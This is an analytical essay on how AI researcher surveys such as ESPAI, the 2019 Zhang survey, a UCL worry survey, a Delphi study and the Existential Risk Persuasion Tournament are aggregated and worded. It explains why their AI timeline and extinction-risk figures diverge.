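Averaging the two experts' probabilities gives a curve that reflects both forecasts. It rises to 50% by 2040, stays flat for thirty years and then rises to 100%. Averaging their years instead gives a confident forecast for the 2050s, a decade that both experts had ruled out.

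Both methods give an average arrival date of 2055, and they always agree on the average as long as it is finite. But averaging years never gives a more spread-out forecast than averaging probabilities. Averaging years only averages the experts' own uncertainty, while averaging probabilities also includes their disagreement with each other.

The better method depends on why the experts disagree. If their answers differ only because of random error, a date in the middle is a good guess. But if they hold competing theories of AI progress and one of them is right, the 2050s are a poor guess. Disagreements about AI timelines look more like the second case, so with only these two experts, the wide forecast seems to me to reflect the uncertainty better than the narrow one.

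With medians, it mostly doesn't matter whether we combine people's years or their probabilities. A person gives HLMI at least a 20% chance by 2048 exactly when the year they give for a 20% chance is 2048 or earlier. If more than half the group meets one condition, more than half also meets the other, so the median probability and the median year describe the same curve. Adamczewski noticed this in the ESPAI data and suspected that it was a theorem, but he hadn't tried to prove it.

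The counting argument proves that the median gives the same date whether analysts use years or probabilities, for an odd number of people whose curves rise steadily. With an even number, analysts usually average the two middle answers, and the result can depend on whether they average years or probabilities, as it does for the two experts above. In a survey with hundreds of respondents, the two middle answers are usually so close that the choice makes no practical difference.

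The median is stable because it ignores how far the other answers are from the middle. If the first expert in the opening example lowered their answer from 90% to 21%, the median would stay at 20%, but the mean would fall from 38% to 15%. This protects the forecast from careless or absurd answers, but it also discards information from experts who reached an unusual conclusion after careful thought.

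### Reanalyzing the 2023 answers

Adamczewski compared the published method with the one he prefers, which pools the answers about tasks and occupations and then takes the median. He gave the dates at three points on each curve.

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 79 |
| FAOL, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 792 |
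| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 55 |

Adamczewski doesn't explain why his middle date for FAOL differs from the published 2116. He rewrote all the code for his analysis, so a small difference in processing may be the cause.

Most of the 26-year change in the table, from 2047 to 2073, comes from combining two questions that the published analysis kept apart, rather than from using the median. Adamczewski reports that when he kept tasks and occupations separate, his preferred method gave 50% years very similar to the published 2047 and 2116.

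We can check this by averaging the two published curves without using the median. In 2047 the HLMI curve is at 50% and the FAOL curve is at about 17%, so their average is about 34%. In 2110 they are at 80% and 50%, which average to 65%. A straight line between those two averages reaches 50% in 2080. The real curves rise faster at first and then flatten, so their average would reach 50% somewhat earlier, probably in the 2070s. Pooling the questions is therefore enough to explain a date close to 2073.

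| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| After pooling with FAOL, still using the mean (rough estimate) | About 2036 | In the 2070s | After 2110 |
| After also changing to the median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Switching from the mean to the median mainly affects the two ends of the curve, making the 20% date about 12 years later and the 80% date earlier. Neither published curve has passed 80% by 2110, so no average of the two could reach 80% before then. The median reaches 80% in 2103 because only half of the respondents need to give a probability of at least 80%. The last two rows also use different curve families, but this has very little effect.

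Pooling also requires deciding how much weight to give each question. More than twice as many people answered about tasks (1,714) as about occupations (774). Adamczewski gave the questions equal weight by drawing repeatedly from the smaller group's answers. If he had combined all the answers without this adjustment, the tasks question would have had 69% of the weight, and the same straight-line estimate would have been 12 years earlier, at 2068 instead of 2080.

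Adamczewski says he chose the median because it gives the same result for years and probabilities. His confidence that it improves on the mean is "very low", and he considers the mean of probabilities a reasonable option too.

His result for the separate questions shows that a median curve would also put ESPAI's date near 2047, so the difference in averaging does little to distort a comparison with the median date from Müller and Bostrom. The differences in definitions and question formats are a bigger problem for that comparison.

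### How averaging affects the early dates

The averaging method matters much more for someone who wants to know when a milestone becomes a serious possibility. The published abstract gives a 10% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2037, but that figure comes from averaging the probabilities, and few respondents gave answers like it. Among people asked for probabilities, the mean and median answers differ greatly.

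| Chance of reaching the milestone | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 18% | 10% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 35% | 30% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 55% | 50% |
| FAOL within 10 years | 6% | 0% |
| FAOL within 20 years | 12% | 2% |
| FAOL within 50 years | 25% | 10% |

A straight line between the mean answers for FAOL reaches 10% after about 16 years, in 2039. The median answer doesn't reach 10% until 2073, the last year the survey asked about. The choice of average alone accounts for this 34-year difference, because neither date depends on curve fitting or mixing question formats.

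The effect is smaller for HLMI, where the mean is 8 percentage points above the median at 10 years and about 5 points above it at 20 and 40 years.

Later in the forecast, the median overtakes the mean, because most people think the milestone will almost certainly have arrived and the remaining sceptics pull the mean down. Adamczewski found this crossover for tasks, for all occupations, and for each of the four jobs he examined (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). The median curve was always steeper, so it gave a more confident forecast from the same answers.

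### Two groups with opposite views on automating every job

The 80% date for FAOL is as late as 2843 because respondents disagree with each other about when it will arrive much more than each is uncertain about their own forecast. Among answers given in years, the 15th percentiles for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 10, 20 and 35 years, while the 85th percentiles were 100, 200 and 500 years.

A respondent who gave the first set of answers would think FAOL at least 90% likely to arrive more than 40 years before 2100. One who gave the second set would give it less than a 10% chance of arriving by 2100, 77 years after the survey. Neither is especially unsure about 2100, but the average of their probabilities for that year is close to 50%.

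Adamczewski's charts of the whole sample show the same division emerging as the forecast date gets later. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority gives FAOL a very low probability and a minority gives it a high one. For 2080, the answers form the two clusters near 0% and 100%, and by 2200 the median is above the mean. For 2500, most respondents consider FAOL almost certain, but a substantial minority still doesn't, which keeps the mean far below the median.

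When a group is this divided, the mean mostly measures how many people are on each side. If 100 people all answer either 2% or 98%, for example, the mean depends only on how many give each answer.

| People who answer 2% | People who answer 98% | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45 | 45% | 2% |
| 45 | 55 | 55% | 98% |
| 30 | 70 | 69% | 98% |

Ten people change their minds between the first two rows, which raises the mean by about 10 percentage points and the median by 96. A median date can therefore move a long way if a few people near the middle of a divided group switch sides. The mean is steadier, but it gives a forecast of 45% or 55%, which nobody in the group holds.

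In the last row, 70 of the 100 people are almost certain that the milestone will have arrived, but the mean is only 69%. It can't reach 80% until fewer than 19 people answer 2%. In the ESPAI data, some respondents' curves stay low for centuries, which is why the published method gives 2843. The median answer for a 90% chance of FAOL was 100 years, so the 2843 date doesn't mean that a typical researcher expects the last jobs to remain for another eight hundred years.

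Respondents also disagree widely around the median. In 2048, when Adamczewski's pooled forecast reaches 20%, the middle half of respondents range from 1% to 60%. In 2103, when it reaches 80%, they range from 25% to 100%. Some of this spread comes from the difference between the two questions. The "median expert" is also a simplification, since the person in the middle for 2048 may not be in the middle for 2103.

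### A different kind of median in the 2019 survey

Zhang and colleagues also used medians in their 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, but they took the median shape and median scale of the respondents' gamma curves and then drew a single combined curve from those two numbers.

This is different from taking the median probability in each year. Consider three respondents with these curves.

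| | Shape | Scale | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 1 | 20 | 14 years away |
| Respondent B | 2 | 50 | 84 years away |
| Respondent C | 5 | 5 | 23 years away |
| Curve with the median shape and scale | 2 | 20 | 34 years away |

The new curve takes its shape from B and its scale from A, so it may not resemble anyone's forecast. It reaches 50% in 34 years, compared with 23 for the ordinary median and 28 for the mean of probabilities.

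Zhang and colleagues said before the survey that they would use the mean of probabilities. They later switched methods, disclosed the change, and ran the planned analysis as a check. They cite research by Tidwell that found the new method more accurate, and work by Baron and colleagues on how averaging pulls forecasts toward the middle. Someone whose true view is 95% can overstate it by at most 5 percentage points but can understate it by much more. Random errors therefore tend to pull the mean of such answers below 95%.

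In the real data, changing the method made the combined curve steeper but left the 50% year close to 2060. Similarly, using the median for the 2023 ESPAI answers narrowed the forecast without moving its middle very far.

The averaging method can change whether a forecast appears to move earlier or later between surveys. ESPAI's published HLMI date for 2016 was 2061, and the 2019 survey's was 2060, which suggests that the forecast moved one year earlier. When Zhang and colleagues applied their own method to the 2016 answers, they got 2058, which suggests that it moved two years later. They found no significant difference between the two surveys, so neither shift is strong evidence of a trend.

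The definitions also changed. In 2019 most respondents forecast when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) cautions that the 2019 team reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem for 49 people who had also answered in 2016 by giving them the original definition and question format again. The group's combined 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076. This change was much larger than in either comparison of the full samples, but with only 49 people it wasn't statistically significant.

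### Are the 2024 dates comparable with earlier ones?

The full title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents the 2024 wave, ends with "sooner than we thought". The HLMI date did move from 2047 to 2042, and the FAOL date from 2116 to 2098. If the team changed its averaging method between the waves, that change could account for part of each shift.

Portfolio lists the 2024 dates alongside the earlier ones without naming the method used to calculate the new dates. Adamczewski wrote in 2024 that AI Impacts planned to use his code for future waves, but the code can calculate both means and medians, so the plan doesn't show which was used. The team does seem to have kept tasks and occupations separate, since Portfolio gives a date for each. The 2042 date should therefore be compared with 2047, because comparing it with the pooled 2073 would suggest a 31-year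 fall that never happened.

A switch to the median probably wouldn't explain all of the five-year fall in the HLMI date, because the two methods gave very similar 50% years in 2023. The 18-year fall for FAOL is less certain. Adamczewski's rerun of the published method put the 2023 date at 2110, which would make the fall only 12 years. So new code could account for a third of the apparent change, even if the team still averages probabilities.

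The sample is a smaller concern for this comparison, because the 2023 and 2024 waves drew on the same six venues. The 2016 and 2022 waves used only two, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original and added venues had similar opinions. Comparing the 10%, 20% and 80% years fairly between waves would require running the same code, with the same averaging method, on each wave's original answers.

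## How can one survey yield extinction figures of both 5 and 16 percent?

In the 2023 wave of ESPAI, 1,321 people estimated how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Using the median instead of the mean cuts the survey's best-known risk figure by more than two-thirds, but it hardly changes the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving in ESPAI's forecast.

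Those are not the only correct summaries of the answers. Someone writing about this question could truthfully choose any of these sentences:

- The median researcher put the risk at 5%.
- On average, researchers put the risk at 16%.
- Almost half of researchers (47%) put the risk at 10% or more.
- Most researchers (53%) put the risk below 10%.

In their abstract, Grace and colleagues instead report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. This range covers the question above and three others worded differently.

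### How a few high answers raise the mean

Suppose that ten people answer the question as follows:

0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 75%

The fifth and sixth answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The ten answers add up to 162, so the mean is 16.2%. These invented answers match the real median and mean and are about as spread out as the real ones, which had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

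The two highest answers contribute 115 of the 162 points. If both had been 10% instead, the mean would have dropped to 6.7% and the median would still be 5%. If the two people who answered 1% meant one in a million, the mean would fall only to 16.0%. AI Impacts makes the same point about the real survey, where some people who answered 0% or 1% may have meant a tiny fraction of a percent.

Disagreement pulls the mean above the median because the median answer, 5%, is near the bottom of the scale. Other answers can be at most five points lower but up to 95 points higher. Disagreement doesn't pull up the mean chance of HLMI by 2047 in the same way, because the middle answers are near 50%, which leaves about as much room below as above.

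### Why a small shift can double the median

ESPAI respondents could type any probability, and people given that choice tend to pick round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%. Few have a calculation that would separate 6% from 7%, so they pick a number that stands for "unlikely but worth taking seriously". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) instead asked a self-selected audience at a Harvard event to pick from ranges in a reworded version of the question, and their answers averaged 50.5%.

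The published statistics fit this pattern. For the 2023 question above, the 25th and 75th percentiles were 19 points apart, which suggests they were 1% and 20%. In a version about losing control of AI, they were 29 points apart, probably at 1% and 30%. On another ESPAI question, about extremely bad outcomes, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%. So a fifth of respondents gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of them probably answered exactly 5%.

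When answers bunch up like this, the median moves in jumps. If two of the ten invented respondents change their answers from 5% to 10%, the median also rises from 5% to 10%, while the mean rises only from 16.2% to 17.2%.

The real median was close to such a jump in 2023. About 621 of the 1,321 respondents gave at least 10%, and the median is the 661st-highest answer. If 40 more people had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have been 10%, and the mean would have risen by 0.15 percentage points.

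### What changed in 2024?

Portfolio reports that in the next wave, in 2024, the same question had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The median doubled, but the mean rose by only 2.1 points, or about 13%. A reader who sees only the medians will think that AI researchers became twice as worried within about 14 months.

The share of people who gave a probability of at least 10% is a better measure of the change. For 2024, Portfolio reports this share only for the three extinction questions combined, which 1,489 people answered. Of those, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%, and the mean answer was 18.2%. The same combination for 2023 gives about 47% at or above 10% and a mean of 16.6%.

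So the share of researchers on each side of the 10% line changed by about four percentage points. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference in samples this large, though a change in who responded, or in how many people received each version of the question, could account for some of it. The upper quartile in 2024 was at least 25%, because slightly more than a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more.

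The median can also stay the same when answers change a lot. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. This shift was larger than the one in 2024 and in the opposite direction, but the median stayed at 5%. Fewer than half of the people answered 10% or higher in either year, so the median didn't reach 10%, the next popular answer.

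### Four questions about the worst outcomes

ESPAI has four questions about catastrophes on this scale. In the first, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Nearly all respondents receive this question.

Each respondent then receives one of three randomly assigned questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The general version is about future AI advances causing such an outcome. The second is about human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing it. The third is the general version with a 100-year time limit.

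| Question | Wave | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| | 2024 | | 10% | 18.3% | |
| The same, through loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | |
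| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the general version, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| All three extinction questions combined | 2024 | 1,489 | | 18.2% | 51% |

The 2016 wave included only the first of these questions, and its median was also 5%. The 2023 wave added the version limited to 100 years.

In one passage, Grace and colleagues describe the shares in the last column as people who estimated "greater than 10%", but the shares must also include everyone who answered exactly 10%. If 51% had answered more than 10% to the question about loss of control, the median would have been above 10%, and it was exactly 10%. Because 10% was such a popular answer, including it could make the shares much larger.

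In 2023, 2,637 people, or 95% of all respondents, answered one of the three extinction questions. According to AI Impacts, critics who thought only a handful had answered probably looked at a single version of the question.

### Do the answers fit together?

The mean estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was 14.4% within 100 years and 16.2% at any time. These answers are consistent, because the chance within 100 years can't be higher than the chance at any time. Taken at face value, the means imply that respondents placed almost nine-tenths of the risk in the next century.

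The answers about loss of control are inconsistent with the answers about AI advances in general. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could lead to extinction. People could also deliberately use AI to build weapons, for example. The narrower question should get a probability no higher than the broader one, yet in both waves its median was twice as high and its mean several points higher. In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 points, a gap that random assignment is unlikely to explain.

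Support theory could explain this gap, as well as the one between tasks and occupations. People asked about "AI advances" may not think of every way things could go wrong, and naming loss of control gives them a specific one to consider. Some people may also have read the question as asking about the risk if humans couldn't control advanced AI, which would get a higher answer. Nobody has tested either explanation.

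The first question is also hard to reconcile with the other three. "Extremely bad" outcomes should include extinction, probably most kinds of permanent disempowerment, and anything else respondents consider that bad. The question also assumes that HLMI will arrive, which should make a catastrophe more likely. But its mean was only 9% in 2023, compared with 16.6% for the three extinction questions combined, even though nearly the same people answered both.

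One reason may be that respondents to the first question must also assign probability to good outcomes. Someone who might casually say 30% when asked only about a disaster has to take that 30% away from the other four outcomes here. But this doesn't explain why the two means were so close in 2022 (14% and 15.7%) and then moved apart. Between 2022 and 2023, concern fell noticeably on the first question but stayed about the same on the general extinction question.

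### What does "disempowerment" add?

The three extinction questions cover more than the death of everyone. AI Impacts added disempowerment to include futures that would effectively end humanity even if some people were still alive. A world in which people survived but had permanently lost all influence over their future could count.

Someone who sees a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance that humanity survives but is permanently and severely disempowered should answer 10%. A journalist who reports that answer as a 10% risk of extinction overstates the person's estimate tenfold. A respondent's probability for extinction alone can't be higher than their probability for either outcome, so 5% and 16.2% are upper limits on the median and mean for extinction in 2023. ESPAI has no question that shows how far below those limits the true figures are.

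Estimates for extinction alone may be well below those that also cover disempowerment. AI Impacts acknowledges that some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in written comments, and that AI researchers often seem to worry more about other issues. It also warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead, because "extinction" may make people think of causes such as an engineered virus, while "disempowerment" may make them think of machines gradually taking over decisions.

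Grace and colleagues suggest that people who gave a probability to "extremely bad" outcomes were mostly thinking of extinction or disempowerment, because the medians for the different questions are so close. This is weak evidence, because with so many answers at 5% or 10%, the medians were likely to be either the same or several points apart. The means in 2023 also differed widely.

### Does the wording itself promote alarm?

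In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some AI researchers object to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. He also objects that some questions make respondents assume HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and that people could use almost any answer to support an alarming conclusion.

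Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complains that it encourages speculation about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. He thinks this distracts from more urgent problems.

AI Impacts replies to its critics that it asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four ways and got similar answers. Every median in 2023 was 5% or 10%. It concludes that the median researcher puts at least a 5% chance on such an outcome, and that this doesn't depend on the exact question. It reasons that anyone who gives at least 5% to a catastrophe within 100 years, or to one with a particular cause, should give at least as much to a catastrophe at any time and from any cause.

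This reply answers some of the objections. The assumption about HLMI appears only in the question about overall effects, which produced the lowest mean, and not in the three extinction questions. Leaving out the mechanism doesn't seem to have raised the figures either, since the version that named loss of control got higher answers than the general one. Van Erven could fairly respond that "loss of control" is still very vague, and that higher answers to a more specific question don't make the general figure well founded.

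Answers to the four questions differed more than their medians suggest. The means in 2023 ranged from 9% to 19.4%, so the wording could double the result. The medians don't show this difference because most of them could only fall on one of two popular answers.

The bigger weakness is that all four questions mention human extinction. If mentioning it makes people give higher probabilities, it could do so in every version, and the versions would still agree with each other. Comparing them can show the effect of adding a time limit or a cause, but not what people would have said if the survey had not raised the subject.

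### Could 5% really mean one in a million?

In the 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates' estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, which suggests that wording could matter much more than it does in ESPAI. Some participants saw examples of rare events, including a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and they also had to answer in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage.

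AI Impacts doubts that this is a serious problem for its survey. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, and it's hard to see why they would type 5. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and those answers can't all be failed attempts to enter a tiny number. This is a good argument that people didn't simply round up. It is less convincing if respondents formed their beliefs while reading the question, because examples of rare events might then lead them to a different belief.

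If comparisons with other low-probability risks brought estimates down, people who have thought about the subject for longer should give lower answers, because they should already have come across such risks. But their median for the extinction questions was 9%, compared with 5% among people who had thought about it little or very little. Grace and colleagues point out, however, that people may think a lot about AI's effects because they are already worried. The comparison therefore can't show how thinking about rare events would affect an ordinary respondent.

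### Did the questions drive sceptics away?

Dietterich's refusal suggests another way the wording could have raised the figures. If people who found the questions alarmist quit the survey, the remaining respondents would be more worried than researchers in general.

Few people left once they had started answering. AI Impacts considers a pessimistic case in which the least concerned 5% dropped out before the end, and the least concerned 5% of those who remained skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is still 5%. The mean would change more, falling from 16.2% to about 14.6% for the general question if all the missing people had answered 0%.

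In 2023, a larger group of 492 people, 15% of everyone who opened the survey, left without answering anything. Of the 2,704 people who answered the question about an extremely bad outcome, about 1,563 gave it at least a 5% chance. If all 492 had answered and given it less than 5%, those 1,563 would make up only 49% of the enlarged group of 3,196, and the median would fall just below 5%.

That is an extreme assumption. Those people could have seen at most the first three pages of questions, and only the third mentions extinction, so many of them probably left for other reasons. The invitation also didn't mention risk. People who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions, so that figure can't come from a group of people already very worried about AI.

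Some of the bias may have lowered the estimates instead. People in Asia were less likely to take part, and respondents who had done their undergraduate studies there gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America.

Grace defends ESPAI in Scientific American without claiming that its probabilities are accurate. She says it's important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that there should be at least one survey about it. ESPAI's answers are good enough for that purpose, since a large share of researchers gave such outcomes a non-negligible probability. They are much less useful for deciding whether the risk is 2%, 5% or 16%. As Dietterich says, most respondents probably didn't carry out a careful risk analysis, and nobody asked them to justify their numbers.

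The team could test part of Dietterich's objection with existing answers. In 2023, about half of respondents were asked about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction. Comparing their extinction estimates with those of the other respondents would show whether thinking about ordinary problems first lowers people's estimates. To test the effect of rare-event examples, the team could show the lightning comparison to a random group of researchers in a future survey.

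## Why do other surveys of AI catastrophe give such different numbers?

Outside ESPAI, published estimates of AI catastrophe range from about 1 in 30 million to more than 20%. In a survey of over 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry, while ESPAI's medians are 5% and 10%. Most of these results are compatible, even where they seem to conflict, because the surveys asked about different things. They also asked different people, and it's often impossible to say how much of the difference between two results comes from that.

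### What do researchers worry about most?

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words. The team, based at University College London, emailed 99,516 authors of AI-related preprints in June and July 2024 and kept 4,260 surveys for analysis. Of these, 3,718 included a written response to this question. The researchers sorted the responses by hand into 51 categories, assigning each response to as many as three.

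About 126 answers (3.4%) were classified as existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

The 3.4% is a share of answers, while ESPAI's 5% is a probability. A researcher who sees a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and who also sees AI filling social media with false news now, could sensibly answer "misinformation" to the first survey and "10%" to ESPAI. Even if every AI researcher put the risk of extinction at 10%, the share who named it as their main worry could be zero.

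The 3.4% figure also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. ESPAI's extinction questions cover permanent disempowerment too, and one of them is about losing control of AI. O'Donovan and colleagues counted these worries separately, with 4.0% of answers under alignment and control and 1.0% under disempowerment. Because an answer could go into several categories, the three together cover between 4.0% and 8.4% of the answers. The top of that range is close to the share for misinformation. But merging categories would also raise the shares for other worries. Nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

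Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, similarly writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about control or alignment. But the article's full title includes the answer "Our survey suggests not", which the survey can't show because it let people name only one worry and didn't record what else concerned them.

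Doubt about whether advanced AI will arrive doesn't explain the low share either, because most respondents who expected AGI worried more about something else. About half of the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that only 5% of that group named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who thought AGI wasn't inevitable.

The samples also differ. The London team wrote to anyone who had posted a paper in one of four AI-related subject areas, including people who apply AI in other sciences, while ESPAI surveys authors at leading AI venues. This may have affected the 3.4%, but we can explain the large gap from ESPAI's figure without it. Finding out whether the two groups really think differently would require asking the same people both questions.

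O'Donovan and colleagues criticize ESPAI for asking researchers to estimate the probability of extinction, because this leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They're right that ESPAI's extinction figures can't show how extinction ranks among researchers' concerns. Their own question is better for that purpose, but it doesn't measure how likely researchers think extinction is.

In a third format, respondents say whether they agree with a statement, which tends to produce much higher numbers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A person can think that researchers should be concerned about many things at once, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and worries most about jobs could easily agree.

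Even with identical wording, the share who agree can depend heavily on who is answering. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares two polls that asked whether people agreed with a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. The polls also differed in date and setting, which could have contributed to the gap.

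### How bad does a catastrophe have to be?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much more alarming figures. The survey asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk from AI. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years if governments and companies carry on as they are. If governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risks, the experts still put five of the 24 above 10% and all of them above 5%.

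The study used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk, the experts spread their probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The highest level included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to something less tangible, such as democracy.

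The threshold of a million deaths is about one in 8,000 of the world's population. An event could kill several times that many people and leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive. The financial threshold of $100 billion is lower still. Spread over a million deaths, it comes to $100,000 each, whereas American regulators usually value preventing one death at around $10 million or more. A cyberattack that cost the world economy $100 billion and killed nobody would count.

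The five risks that stayed above 10% show how much the definition of catastrophe matters. They are dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Neither environmental harm nor inequality and unemployment is likely to wipe out humanity by 2030, but either could plausibly do $100 billion of damage.

Dangerous capabilities received the highest figure in the Delphi survey, a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 with no extra precautions. AI experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median of 0.02% for human extinction from AI by the same year, about a thousandth of the Delphi figure. The most obvious reason for the gap is that extinction is a higher threshold of harm than catastrophe. The Delphi figure is also a mean instead of a median, and the surveys took place three years apart with different experts.

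Saeri and colleagues describe their 10% threshold as a reference level for comparing risks, and say that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across it. They also acknowledge that the parts of the definition may not match in severity, and that some experts may have concentrated on the kind of harm easiest to quantify. As they describe the scale, the second-highest level covers losses of up to $10 billion and the highest begins above $100 billion, so it isn't clear where an expert should have placed a $50 billion loss.

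The five-level scale may also have raised the figures, because people tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they are offered. An expert who had little idea how bad a risk would be, and so gave each level the same probability, would have reported a one-in-five chance of catastrophe. The experts did distinguish between the risks, so they can't all have done this. But if some of them leaned towards an even spread, that would help explain why even the mildest of the 24 risks came out above 5%. The team could test this by giving some experts a scale with three levels below catastrophe and others a scale with six.

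Readers may also be tempted to add the risks together. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9^18 = 85%

However, the risks overlap. The paper notes that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would plausibly belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the overlap were complete, the overall chance would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The published results are therefore consistent with an overall chance of anywhere from 21.5% to more than 85% over the next five years.

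### What happens when the same people forecast both?

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, gives a cleaner measure of how much the threshold matters, because the same people forecast both extinction and a lesser catastrophe. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the participants. They worked in teams through four stages of forecasting and discussion. Hadshar, another co-author of the institute's reports, says the tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

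The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. That is about 800 million people, or 800 times as many as in the Delphi study's definition. These are the median forecasts for 2100.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
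| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the figures for any cause, and *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives the figures for AI catastrophe.

The experts' AI forecast is four times as high when the outcome is the death of a tenth of humanity rather than extinction (12% instead of 3%), and the superforecasters' is about five times as high. The people, the deadline and the format were the same for both outcomes, so the definition of the outcome must account for nearly all of the difference. ESPAI has no question about the death of a tenth of humanity, so its 5% can be compared only with the experts' 3% for extinction, not with their 12%.

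The table also shows the effect of who answers. Experts and superforecasters received identical questions, but the experts' probability of extinction from AI was about eight times as high. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, and the debate did little to narrow the gap. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others.

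The eightfold gap between the experts and the superforecasters may partly reflect who took part, rather than how much they knew about AI. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Experts who agreed to spend months debating catastrophic risks, and who stayed until the end, may not be typical of the field.

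Even so, the experts' median of 3% is close to ESPAI's 5% in the same year. The tournament required far more thought than a survey that takes about 16 minutes. But it also asked a narrower question, about extinction by 2100, whereas ESPAI's general question included disempowerment and had no deadline. The narrower question would tend to lower the answer, and the high share of effective altruists probably raised it. We can't tell from the two medians whether months of deliberation made any difference.

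People who quote the tournament often attach its numbers to the wrong group or the wrong risk. Saeri and colleagues write that the tournament's forecasters put extinction from AI at roughly 3%, but only the experts did. Discussing the results with Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, at one point recalled the forecasts for extinction from AI as 6% and 1%, which are the figures for extinction from any cause.

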